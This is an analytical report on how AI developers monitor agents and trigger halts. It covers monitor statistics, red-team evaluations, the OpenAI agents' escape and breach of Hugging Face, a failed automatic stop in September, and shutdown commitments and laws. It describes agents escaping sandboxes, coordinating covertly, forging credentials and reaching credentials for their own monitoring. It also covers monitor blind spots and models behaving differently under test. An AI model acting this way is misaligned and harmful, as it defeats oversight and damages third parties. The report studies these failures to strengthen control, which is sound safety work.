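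In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have undetected severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that affect most of what they do). If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The trigger acts after the monitor detects something. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and setting off automated safeguards or human review. The trigger determines which of these follows and how much is halted. Most published results cover only detection. Axios notes that Anthropic has focused more on whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

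### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A monitor that flagged every run would catch every attack, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Testers usually set the false-alarm rate first. They score many ordinary runs, choose the threshold that only an agreed share of those runs reach, and then measure the share of attacks that reach it.

Suppose a company scores 100,000 ordinary runs with two monitors and sets each monitor's threshold to allow 5,000 false alarms. Both monitors catch 190 of 200 attacks. When the company allows only 100 false alarms, the first monitor still catches 180 attacks, but the second catches only 60. The two monitors are equally good for a trigger that blocks a single step, where false alarms do little harm, but the first is much better for a trigger that shuts down a whole system. A company that uses one monitor for both kinds of trigger should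 measure its detection rate at both thresholds.

Ordinary runs matter as much as attacks, and testers need many more of them. If a monitor raises one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary runs, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.6%. If 10 runs in a million are dangerous, its precision could be as high as about 25% or lower than 0.2%.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, gives results for the monitor that watched the company's own staff using Claude Code. The last column of this table is calculated from those results, and shows how high the true miss rate could be at 95% confidence:

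| Test runs | Caught | True miss rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 187 artificial runs with subtle attacks | 91% | 13% |
| 46 attack runs from outside researchers | 98% | 10% |
| 37 simple attack runs from AISI | 100% | 8% |
| 5 real runs, edited by hand | 100% | 45% |

For a perfect score, the calculation is simple. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* attacks is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a perfect score can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

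- *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

After 40 attacks without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss in 300 attacks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Anthropic called this an early pilot evaluation and used older Claude models to generate some of the test material. It reported detection rates but no false-alarm rate, though it said the monitor flagged around 10,000 items a week in real use. The detection rates may be high partly because the attacks were easy.

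### Forty attacks, ten trials each

Another Anthropic test went much worse. According to Axios, the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half of the attacks got past it all ten times, and it caught only 8 of the 40 every time.

Axios also gives a figure of 50% for the malicious behaviour that the monitoring caught. This can only be the share of attacks that it caught at least once, because the average over all 400 trials has to be lower:

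| Number of attacks | Times caught, out of 10 | Total detections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 to 9 | 12 to 108 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 |
| All 40 | | 92 to 188 of 400, or 23% to 47% |

If the monitor had a 35% chance of catching any attack on any trial, the middle of that range, an attack would escape all ten trials only about 1.3% of the time. The test should then have produced perhaps one attack that always escaped and almost certainly none that the monitor always caught. Instead, 20 attacks always escaped and 8 were always caught. Whether the monitor catches an attack therefore depends mostly on the attack and very little on luck.

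An average detection rate hides this and can lead a company to the wrong remedy. In this test, running the monitor ten times and halting if any trial raised an alarm would have caught 50% of attacks, not the almost 99% one would expect from the average of 35% per trial. More trials might have caught some of the 20 missed attacks, since an attack that escapes ten trials could still have a detection rate as high as 26%. But the company would do better to find out what the 20 attacks had in common and build a different monitor for them.

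The split also weakens one of Anthropic's main arguments. The *Sabotage Risk Report* argues that a low detection rate may be enough against some kinds of sabotage, because a handful of clear detections would lead Anthropic to restrict or modify the model. A model that had to make ten separate attempts, each with a 35% chance of detection, would escape notice only about 1% of the time. But a model that kept to one kind of attack might make all ten attempts in the monitor's blind spot. The argument also doesn't cover a single action that does irreversible harm, though Anthropic expects most routes to catastrophe to take at least a few days to become irreversible.

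Running the monitor ten times on each attack gives a better estimate of how reliably it catches that attack, but there are still only 40 attacks. Even if they were a random sample of some larger set, the share of that set that always escapes could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

### Who chooses the attacks

The 7% limit after 40 successes assumes that testers drew their attacks at random from those a dangerous model would make. No tester can do this, because the model may not exist yet.

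AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. Running more attacks of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. If a company ran 3,000 easily caught attacks and its monitor missed six, it would have a precise estimate of the miss rate, but only for that kind of attack.

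Control evaluations would be more useful if several groups designed attacks separately and the published result was the highest miss rate for any one group, instead of the pooled rate. If a trigger misses 23% of one group's 100 attacks and 0.2% of the 900 attacks from nine other groups, the pooled miss rate is about 2.5%, which greatly understates the risk from a model that behaves like the first group.

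Outsiders can also look for weaknesses that a company's own staff wouldn't think of. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026). Anthropic has since patched some of them, and none severely undermined the main claims of its *Sabotage Risk Report*.

Some outside reviews involve less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the August report itself when they assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A review like this can check whether a company's reasoning is coherent, but not whether its monitor works. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions.

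### Past incidents and ordinary traffic

Testing a trigger on real misbehaviour avoids some of the problems of invented attacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and on simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system.

In a recorded incident in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

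A day is plenty of time to stop an agent. But OpenAI overhauled its response system after the incident, and it's much easier to catch an attack after studying it. The result is good evidence that the same thing wouldn't go unnoticed twice. Whether a page a day early would have led to a halt also depends on how many false pages the same settings would have produced that week, since staff who had already dismissed 50 might have dismissed this one too.

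Testing a monitor against staff reports has a similar problem. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees probably notice mainly the obvious cases, so a monitor that caught only those could also flag every session they reported.

Auditors can take a closer look at ordinary runs that raised no alarm, which can reveal misbehaviour that both the monitor and the staff missed. This works well for common misbehaviour. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged runs involved an agent ignoring a restriction, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Audits are very unlikely to catch rare misbehaviour. In the example of a million runs with 10 dangerous ones, the monitor missed one dangerous run and left about 999,000 runs unflagged. A random sample of 10,000 of those would have about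 a 1% chance of including the dangerous run.

Simulated attacks and audits can each catch some of what the other misses. Simulations can test for something that has never happened, and audits can find problems that nobody thought to simulate, as long as those problems happen often enough.

### From the alert to the halt

When an OpenAI agent got online from a training sandbox, detection worked well. According to the company's incident report, quoted in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Someone killed the run 2.5 hours after that.

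A test of the monitor alone would have counted this as a success. The reactor at Salem had the same kind of fault, when the sensors correctly signalled a shutdown and the breakers stuck. To find such faults, a company has to test everything between the agent's action and the halt:

- chance of a timely halt = *c* × *d* × *k* × *r* × *q*

Here *c* is the chance that the monitor covers the run at all, *d* the chance that it flags the run, *k* the chance that later filters keep the flag, *r* the chance that a reviewer recognises the danger, and *q* the chance that the halt comes in time. Each is conditional on passing all the earlier stages. In Anthropic's largest test, *d* was 91%. If *r* is 80% and the other three are 90%, the chance of a timely halt is 53%. A fully automatic trigger has no reviewer, which removes *r* and improves *q*, but the other stages remain.

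Anthropic's February figures show how much can depend on the untested stages. The monitor examined at least 10% of the commands and code edits for over 90% of staff, each time reviewing everything the agent had done so far in the session. If it picked 10% of actions at random, it would almost certainly check a session of 50 actions at least once, but would have only a 41% chance of checking a session of five. A second model then filtered out common false alarms from the roughly 10,000 weekly flags. A tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

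Anthropic tested the first model but not the filter, so the 91% would have been the same even if the filter had thrown out a real attack along with thousands of harmless sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't evaluated its monitors from end to end, or tested how well its staff's follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model. Three days after publishing its April update on Mythos Preview, it also corrected the update to say that people had attacked one key component of its training monitor, not the full system.

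The first factor, *c*, can also fall to zero without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those filters look for dangerous requests from people rather than misbehaviour by agents, but a monitor for agents could be off in the same way. No laboratory test would have revealed that the filters were off, because they might have worked perfectly in the laboratory.

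*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test of OpenAI's monitoring. Over three weeks in July and August, Rein and Kaufman, from METR and Redwood Research, studied OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions and interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to estimate what fraction of the agents' activity the monitor covered and determine whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. The test didn't cover changes that OpenAI was making at the time, so it isn't evidence for or against the newer system.

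The whole chain needs its own drill, in addition to tests of its parts. The company would plant a harmless but dangerous-looking run in its live system, without telling the people on call, and time each step until the agent stopped. Someone would then check that the agent and any jobs it had started on other machines had stopped, and that its passwords no longer worked.

The slowest drills matter more than the average. If nine halts take 5 minutes and one takes three hours because the only person with the right permissions is asleep, the average is 22.5 minutes, which is within a 30-minute limit. Drills are also expensive, so there won't be many. After 20 successes out of 20, the chain could still fail up to 14% of the time. But even one drill can reveal an ordinary fault, such as a filter that somebody switched off. Monthly drills would have found a fault like Anthropic's ten months sooner.

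### Models that suspect a test

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested without writing it down. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview during behavioural tests and found unwritten suspicions in about 29% of transcripts. The model seemed more aware of being tested than Claude Opus 4.6.

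*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI paper (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the obvious worry that models behave well when they suspect a test and badly otherwise. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions, and the gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

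One possible explanation is that an agent tries harder to get past a restriction when it mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence. If so, tests like these exaggerate how often agents misbehave. But this evidence is about models that misread a test, and a model that wanted to deceive its developers would have a reason to read it correctly. It would then behave better in tests than in real use, so the tests would understate how often it misbehaves.

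A model's suspicion that it is being tested does less damage to a control evaluation than to a test of whether the model would misbehave. The testers have often told the attacking model to attack, so it hardly matters if the model realises that the setting is artificial. But if the model held back, its attacks would be weak and make the monitor look better than it is. The monitor is usually a model as well, and might be more alert when a run looks staged. Testers can check for this by hiding attacks among real runs and seeing whether the detection rate falls.

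OpenAI has started tracking the gap between tests and real use directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of training and internal use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Comparing tests with real use works for common situations, such as an agent running into a restriction, because there are thousands of real cases. There are hardly any real cases of a serious attempt to sabotage the monitoring, so evaluators will have to estimate the detection rate for such attempts from simulations for some time.

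## What AI companies have built and how it worked in real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on that test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the monitors covered most of its staff's use of coding agents and many training runs of its most advanced models. According to AiNews, one monitor, powered by GPT-5.4, reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes.

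The test, called ExploitGym, ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure what its models could do when unrestricted. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that refuses dangerous requests, since the filter would lower the score. But a monitor affects the score only if it halts a run, so OpenAI could have left one on to watch the models without distorting the result.

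### The Hugging Face breach

During the period that METR (2026) investigated, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and 700 of them went on to join the attack. The first message dates from 12 May, almost ten weeks before OpenAI began stopping the runs. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several earlier chances:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
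- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
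- By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, the security tool raised another alert. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

The decision on 27 June is the most troubling because the responders had found the right evidence. OpenAI's report doesn't include their reasoning, but an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, where hacking is expected. A narrower rule, such as halting any agent that attacks a system outside its assigned target, would have left less to their judgment.

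The 5 July halt failed when OpenAI restarted the agents. Staff had closed the routes they had found, but the leaders in charge didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the agents found new routes within about a day. If OpenAI had required an explanation of the agents' behaviour before restarting them, it might have realised how important the message board was before the breach.

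On 19 July the delay also let agents read 956 stored secrets within three hours of the alert. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which might let an agent switch off its own monitoring. Pausing the runs 30 minutes after the alert would have prevented this.

Stopping every copy of the main model took longer still. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it shut down another version that had been running with little traffic. Responders also had to clean up what the agents had left behind, including 22 administrator accounts. A company can't stop a model completely unless it knows everywhere the model is running and what the model has started elsewhere.

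OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough, but the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach and staff let the run continue. The claim is therefore reassuring only if staff would now respond differently to a page.

A cruder trigger, such as a limit on effort per task, might also have helped. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned. A limit would have ended many of these runs early, but it would also have prevented OpenAI from measuring what its models could do with unlimited persistence.

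Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped because it doubted it had permission to attack Hugging Face, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible, but neither behaviour removes the need for an external way to halt them.

### How OpenAI's monitoring works now

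Reading everything an agent does with a powerful model would be expensive, so OpenAI starts with cheap checks and escalates. OpenAI (October 2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response:

1. Activation probes check the model's internal activity at every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word.
2. A second model reviews what the probes flag.
3. An investigative agent looks into the cases that still seem worrying.
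4. A further automated investigation follows before people respond.

OpenAI said in August that the later layers examine the agent's commands, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

The layers save money. Suppose probes add 2% to the cost of a session and a full investigation costs as much as the session itself. Investigating every session would double the bill, while running probes on every session and investigating one in ten would add 12%. But if the probes miss a dangerous session, the better investigators never see it, so the probes need a low threshold, even if most of what they flag is harmless.

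OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model to produce output). A company spokesperson said customers wouldn't pay for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total inference compute it monitors. If the share were half, monitoring would add about 10% to that total.

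The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, which may be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks, it also covers all other tool use. These rules would have covered the July runs.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to issue this alert after its monitoring picks up the activity, and the alert then starts the 30-minute limit of the default-to-pause rule. An agent could therefore run for an hour after detection with both limits met, long enough to issue 360 commands at one every ten seconds.

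By OpenAI's own description, people have to pause a run if staff can't clear the flag in time. The Next Web's article says the run "stops", which makes the rule sound automatic. OpenAI is working on software that would terminate a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The software would help if an engineer slept through the page, but the run would continue if someone answered and then hesitated. A timer that ended the run unless staff documented that the flag was a false alarm would cover both cases.

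OpenAI also plans to add "deception-based tripwires". In computer security, these are usually decoys much like Bostrom's honey pot, such as a fake password that no legitimate job would use. Decoys can be far more precise than a monitor that judges intentions. Suppose a decoy catches half of the 10 dangerous runs in a million and produces one false alarm. Five of its six alarms would be correct, a precision of 83%. That would justify a much larger automatic halt than a precision of 0.9%. However, agents that share notes, as they did in July, could warn each other about a decoy.

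### Which halts are automatic

Whether software can halt an agent without a person depends on where the agent is running:

| Where the agent is running | What happens | Who halts it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with automatic review | Repeated refusals end the turn | Software |
| Long sessions with the 2026 long-running model | The monitor pauses the session | Software, and the user can resume |
| Research training and tests | A severe alert pages three teams | Usually people |
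| Customers' agents, if OpenAI can link their requests | OpenAI blocks further requests | Software |
| Other customers' agents that OpenAI monitors | The customer can receive an alert | The customer |

Codex has an automatic reviewer partly because people are bad at approving an agent's actions one by one. Some users get tired of the interruptions and turn off all the sandbox's restrictions, according to OpenAI. Others approve commands without understanding them. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had written rules that let broad classes of commands leave the sandbox without approval. If halting an agent depended on these users, it would often happen too late or not at all.

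OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions went on, a weakness that the monitor for long sessions has to deal with. When the monitor pauses a session because the agent has crossed a limit, the user may only need to restate the limit before letting the agent continue.

Halting a customer's agent is harder because OpenAI runs only part of it. The customer's software sends a request to OpenAI, the model replies with the next step, and the customer's software carries it out. OpenAI can stop the agent only by refusing its next request, so it has to recognise which requests belong to the same piece of work.

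OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that OpenAI can block the rest of a conversation if the connection to its model preserves enough of the conversation. Otherwise, the monitor can only send an alert, if the customer has set up a way to receive it. This monitoring doesn't cover Chat Completions, another way of connecting to the models, although other safety checks apply.

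The guide doesn't specify which models the system covers. But in a statement reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI has said that it has "universal monitoring" for risky actions and misalignment across all agentic applications of Astra. Even if that includes every customer's agent, an agent can be monitored without having an automatic halt. A hospital that uses GPT-6 Astra would need to check that its own connection allows OpenAI to stop the agent.

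The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so an action may be complete before the block arrives. A "paused" request in an alert means only that OpenAI has registered a block. The customer still has to check whether the work has stopped and undo any damage. Customers have no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm is more disruptive here than in Codex, where the user can type another message to continue.

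### The automatic stop that failed in September

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training reached the internet from a sandbox that should have prevented it. Stan's account of OpenAI's incident report gives the following times:

| Time since the agent first got through | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitor raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff stop the run by hand |

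OpenAI said that the training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Stan's account doesn't explain why, or what happened between the acknowledgement and the manual stop.

The alert may have failed to stop the run for several reasons, each of which needs a different repair. It may never have reached the stopping software, or the software may have tried to stop the run and failed. The alert may have fallen just below the threshold for an automatic halt. Staff may then have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, much as the operators at Salem didn't notice that their breakers had failed. A trigger should therefore confirm that the agent has stopped and raise a louder alarm if it hasn't.

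The quick acknowledgement may have made things worse. Paging software commonly stops contacting other people once somebody acknowledges an alert. If that person then gets stuck, nobody else knows that the agent is still running. The planned software for unanswered pages wouldn't have helped, because somebody had answered this one within three minutes.

OpenAI had published its default-to-pause rule a month earlier. If this alert was in the most serious category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. If it wasn't, the categories need changing, because an agent that escapes a closed sandbox has crossed a security boundary.

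OpenAI noticed the problem much faster in September than in July. After agents regained internet access on 8 July, the alert that led to the shutdown took about eleven and a half days to arrive. In September, the alert took 12 minutes. But the time from the alert to a manual stop fell only from about five and a half hours to two and a half. Two incidents aren't enough to establish a trend, but they suggest that OpenAI had improved its monitor much more than its trigger.

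After the halt failed, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would never resume training the model involved. If a training run cost $1 million a day, pausing it for half an hour would waste about $21,000. Even if only one severe alert in 100 were real, the 99 needless pauses would cost about $2 million in total, which would be cheap if the hundredth prevented a weeks-long shutdown of several large projects.

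### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks and stops models across its research infrastructure. OpenAI says it covers all research inference and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Halting the output stops the agent and also stops any reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt its tasks before training can reward the attempts.

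Control Room is fail-closed, but it can't send a stop order when it is down. The machines running the models must therefore depend on something from Control Room to keep running, such as a permission that expires unless Control Room renews it.

A design like this would also explain the delay. If permissions last 30 seconds and staff decide to halt a model just after a machine has renewed its permission, the machine can keep going for another 30 seconds and may then need a few more to stop. Shorter permissions would make halts faster, but would also make a brief network fault more likely to interrupt harmless work. An agent that issues one command every ten seconds could issue three or four in 35 seconds, compared with 180 in half an hour.

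One fault in a fail-closed system can stop all the research that depends on it. If Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, OpenAI would lose about 43 minutes of research inference a month. Researchers with urgent deadlines might ask for a way around it, and each exception could let a model keep running during a real emergency.

The permissions would also need protection. In July, agents forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services. If an agent could forge permission to run, the halt would fail even if Control Room stayed up. The keys that create the permissions should therefore be on machines that no agent can reach.

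How much would Control Room have helped in September? The answer depends on where the two and a half hours went:

| What happens after the alert | How long the agent is online |
|---|---|
| An automatic trigger halts it through Control Room | About 13 minutes |
| Staff decide to halt it after 30 minutes | About 43 minutes |
| Staff take two and a half hours to decide | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

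If the staff member decided quickly and then struggled to find or stop the run, Control Room would have solved almost the whole problem. It would also have made up for a broken automatic stop, as long as the monitor's alert could trigger Control Room without a person. But if the staff member spent the time deciding what the alert meant, a faster switch would have saved almost no time.

Control Room wouldn't have changed the first 12 minutes, when the agent was online without anyone knowing, and it wouldn't have retrieved anything the agent had already sent out. Stopping a model's output doesn't stop programs the model has started on other companies' computers, which was one reason the July clean-up was so difficult.

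A complete list of running models would have been more useful in July, for finding the copies of the model that were still running. It might have revealed one copy several days before OpenAI found it on 29 July. But the list wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when the staff who could have stopped the run advised against doing so.

### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic also uses AI to watch its agents, but its system relies less on stopping whole runs. When it detects something suspicious, it can flag the behaviour, stall a risky action and alert people, according to Axios. A stalled action waits for a decision, so a slow reviewer delays the agent instead of responding too late to prevent the action. Claude Code does something similar when it checks a command before running it.

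Stalling an action works only if the monitor identifies it as risky before it happens. For harm that becomes visible only over a whole session, Anthropic has relied on people reading the results afterwards, according to its February report. That may be enough to discover recurring bad behaviour in a model, but it is much too slow to interrupt a particular agent.

Anthropic expected most catastrophes to take days to become irreversible. In the Hugging Face breach, agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers about 30 hours later. The breach doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because it was not an irreversible catastrophe. But a company whose agents can reach other people's systems also needs to prevent much less severe harms, and a weekly review would not have caught this attack until it was over.

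OpenAI's 30-minute rule is better suited to such cases, although OpenAI may not have followed it in September. The most useful system would stall individual actions when the danger is obvious and automatically pause the whole run when suspicion builds up over time. Each company has published parts of this system, but neither has shown that all the parts work together in a real incident.

Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch stops an agent and revokes its credentials, which Control Room's halt on model output may leave active. Salesforce says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the company's own claim, not a test result. An operator also has to trigger the switch, so it would not have activated on 27 June.

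Axios' survey of kill switches describes no comparable systems at Google, Meta or xAI, though they may have built some without saying much about them. OpenAI's failures are the best documented, but that doesn't mean it is the worst at stopping its agents. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on its models' behaviour over the previous six months, and it disclosed the failed stop within a week. A fair comparison would be possible if other companies published, for each serious alert, when the behaviour began, when the monitor detected it, when the agent actually stopped and whether a person had to stop it.

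## Company promises and laws on shutting AI down

Under all the main promises, bills and laws on stopping AI, a person has to decide that the danger is real or that a deadline has passed, so none of them creates a fully automatic trigger.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the companies' rules on when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. In Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown, while Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of shutdowns with the companies. California's governor wants the state to have its own shutdown power. European Union law provides for stop buttons on some AI systems and for the withdrawal of models from the market.

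| Text | What fires it | Who decides | Who can undo it | Cost of ignoring it | What it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2025 | A model outgrows the company's safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | Lost trust | A promise to pause |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | No fixed level of ability | Anthropic | Anthropic | Lost trust | Case-by-case judgement |
| OpenAI's framework | A model reaches the "Critical" level | OpenAI's leaders | The leaders or the board | Lost trust and a possible state fine | A promise to pause |
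| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A severe alert that staff can't dismiss in time | Staff on call | Staff | No published penalty | A default-to-pause rule |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A "covered incident" | Homeland security secretary | The secretary or a federal court | Up to $20 million a day | A required switch, and a power to order its use |
| AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | The company's decision | The company | The company | No penalty reported | A required switch |
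| California's proposals | An emergency | State officials | Undecided | Undecided | A power to order a shutdown |
| EU stop-button rule | An overseer's decision | The person overseeing the system | The organisation using it | A fine for having no stop button | A required switch |
| EU withdrawal power | Broken rules or a serious risk | European Commission | The Commission or EU courts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A power to order withdrawal |

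OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes closest to an automatic trigger, because it makes pausing the default.

### If-then commitments

The company promises began as if-then commitments, in which a company agrees to put protections in place if its AI has a dangerous ability. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By then, sixteen companies had announced that they would write similar policies.

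Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The "if" is a model that could give a malicious person advice good enough for a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that even a determined user must reliably fail to get this advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, which they would need to run a copy. A company that can't ensure both shouldn't release the model or even store it.

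Such a promise is appealing partly because people can agree on it while disagreeing about how soon the ability will arrive. People who expect it soon get protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing.

It is hard to find out whether a model has the ability, because nobody can run the direct experiment of asking amateurs to make and release a weapon with the model's help. Companies rely mostly on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably can't help amateurs do this, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, meaning that the company acts when tests suggest the model is close to having the ability. Like a lower threshold on a monitor, a buffer leads to more false alarms and fewer misses.

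Some of the early promises were firmer than others. Anthropic and OpenAI tied particular protections to particular levels of AI ability. Google DeepMind planned to choose protections case by case, and wrote that if the protections weren't ready it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which allowed it to continue without pausing.

### How the promises changed

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

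In October 2024 Anthropic tightened the policy by describing more precisely which abilities would require stronger safeguards, but it also widened the exception. If another developer passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic also allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, to avoid rushed tests.

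In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally at fixed levels. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as dialling back the earlier language. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders can at least criticise.

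The argument about rivals is serious, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt binding rules, and that mostly they hadn't. Still, Anthropic weakened the promise as keeping it became more likely to require a sacrifice, as the theory of commitment would predict for a promise that a company can withdraw without penalty.

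OpenAI's first framework rated each model low, medium, high or critical with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model rated medium or below and continue developing one rated high or below. In April 2025 it cut the ratings to two, High and Critical, which describe the model's ability without safeguards. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

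The new version is easier to apply, since staff can rate a model's ability without guessing how well its safeguards work. But it has an exception much like Anthropic's. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly. OpenAI also sets the standard for ending a halt and judges whether it has met that standard.

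Since January 2026, breaking such a promise can lead to a fine in California. A state law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can enforce a civil penalty for violations (Governor of California, 2025), up to $1 million each. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't stop a company from loosening its framework to avoid a pause.

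### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's rule had its first big test in early August 2026, when staff concluded they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

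OpenAI announced the finding the next day and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The earlier rule clearly mattered, and OpenAI acted on it before it was sure. But Astra work that met the new requirements could continue, and OpenAI had set those requirements itself.

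On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tried smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety concerns before. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had made them more urgent.

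| Pause | What prompted it | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| July: OpenAI stops research runs that could execute code or use online tools | The Hugging Face breach | Judgement |
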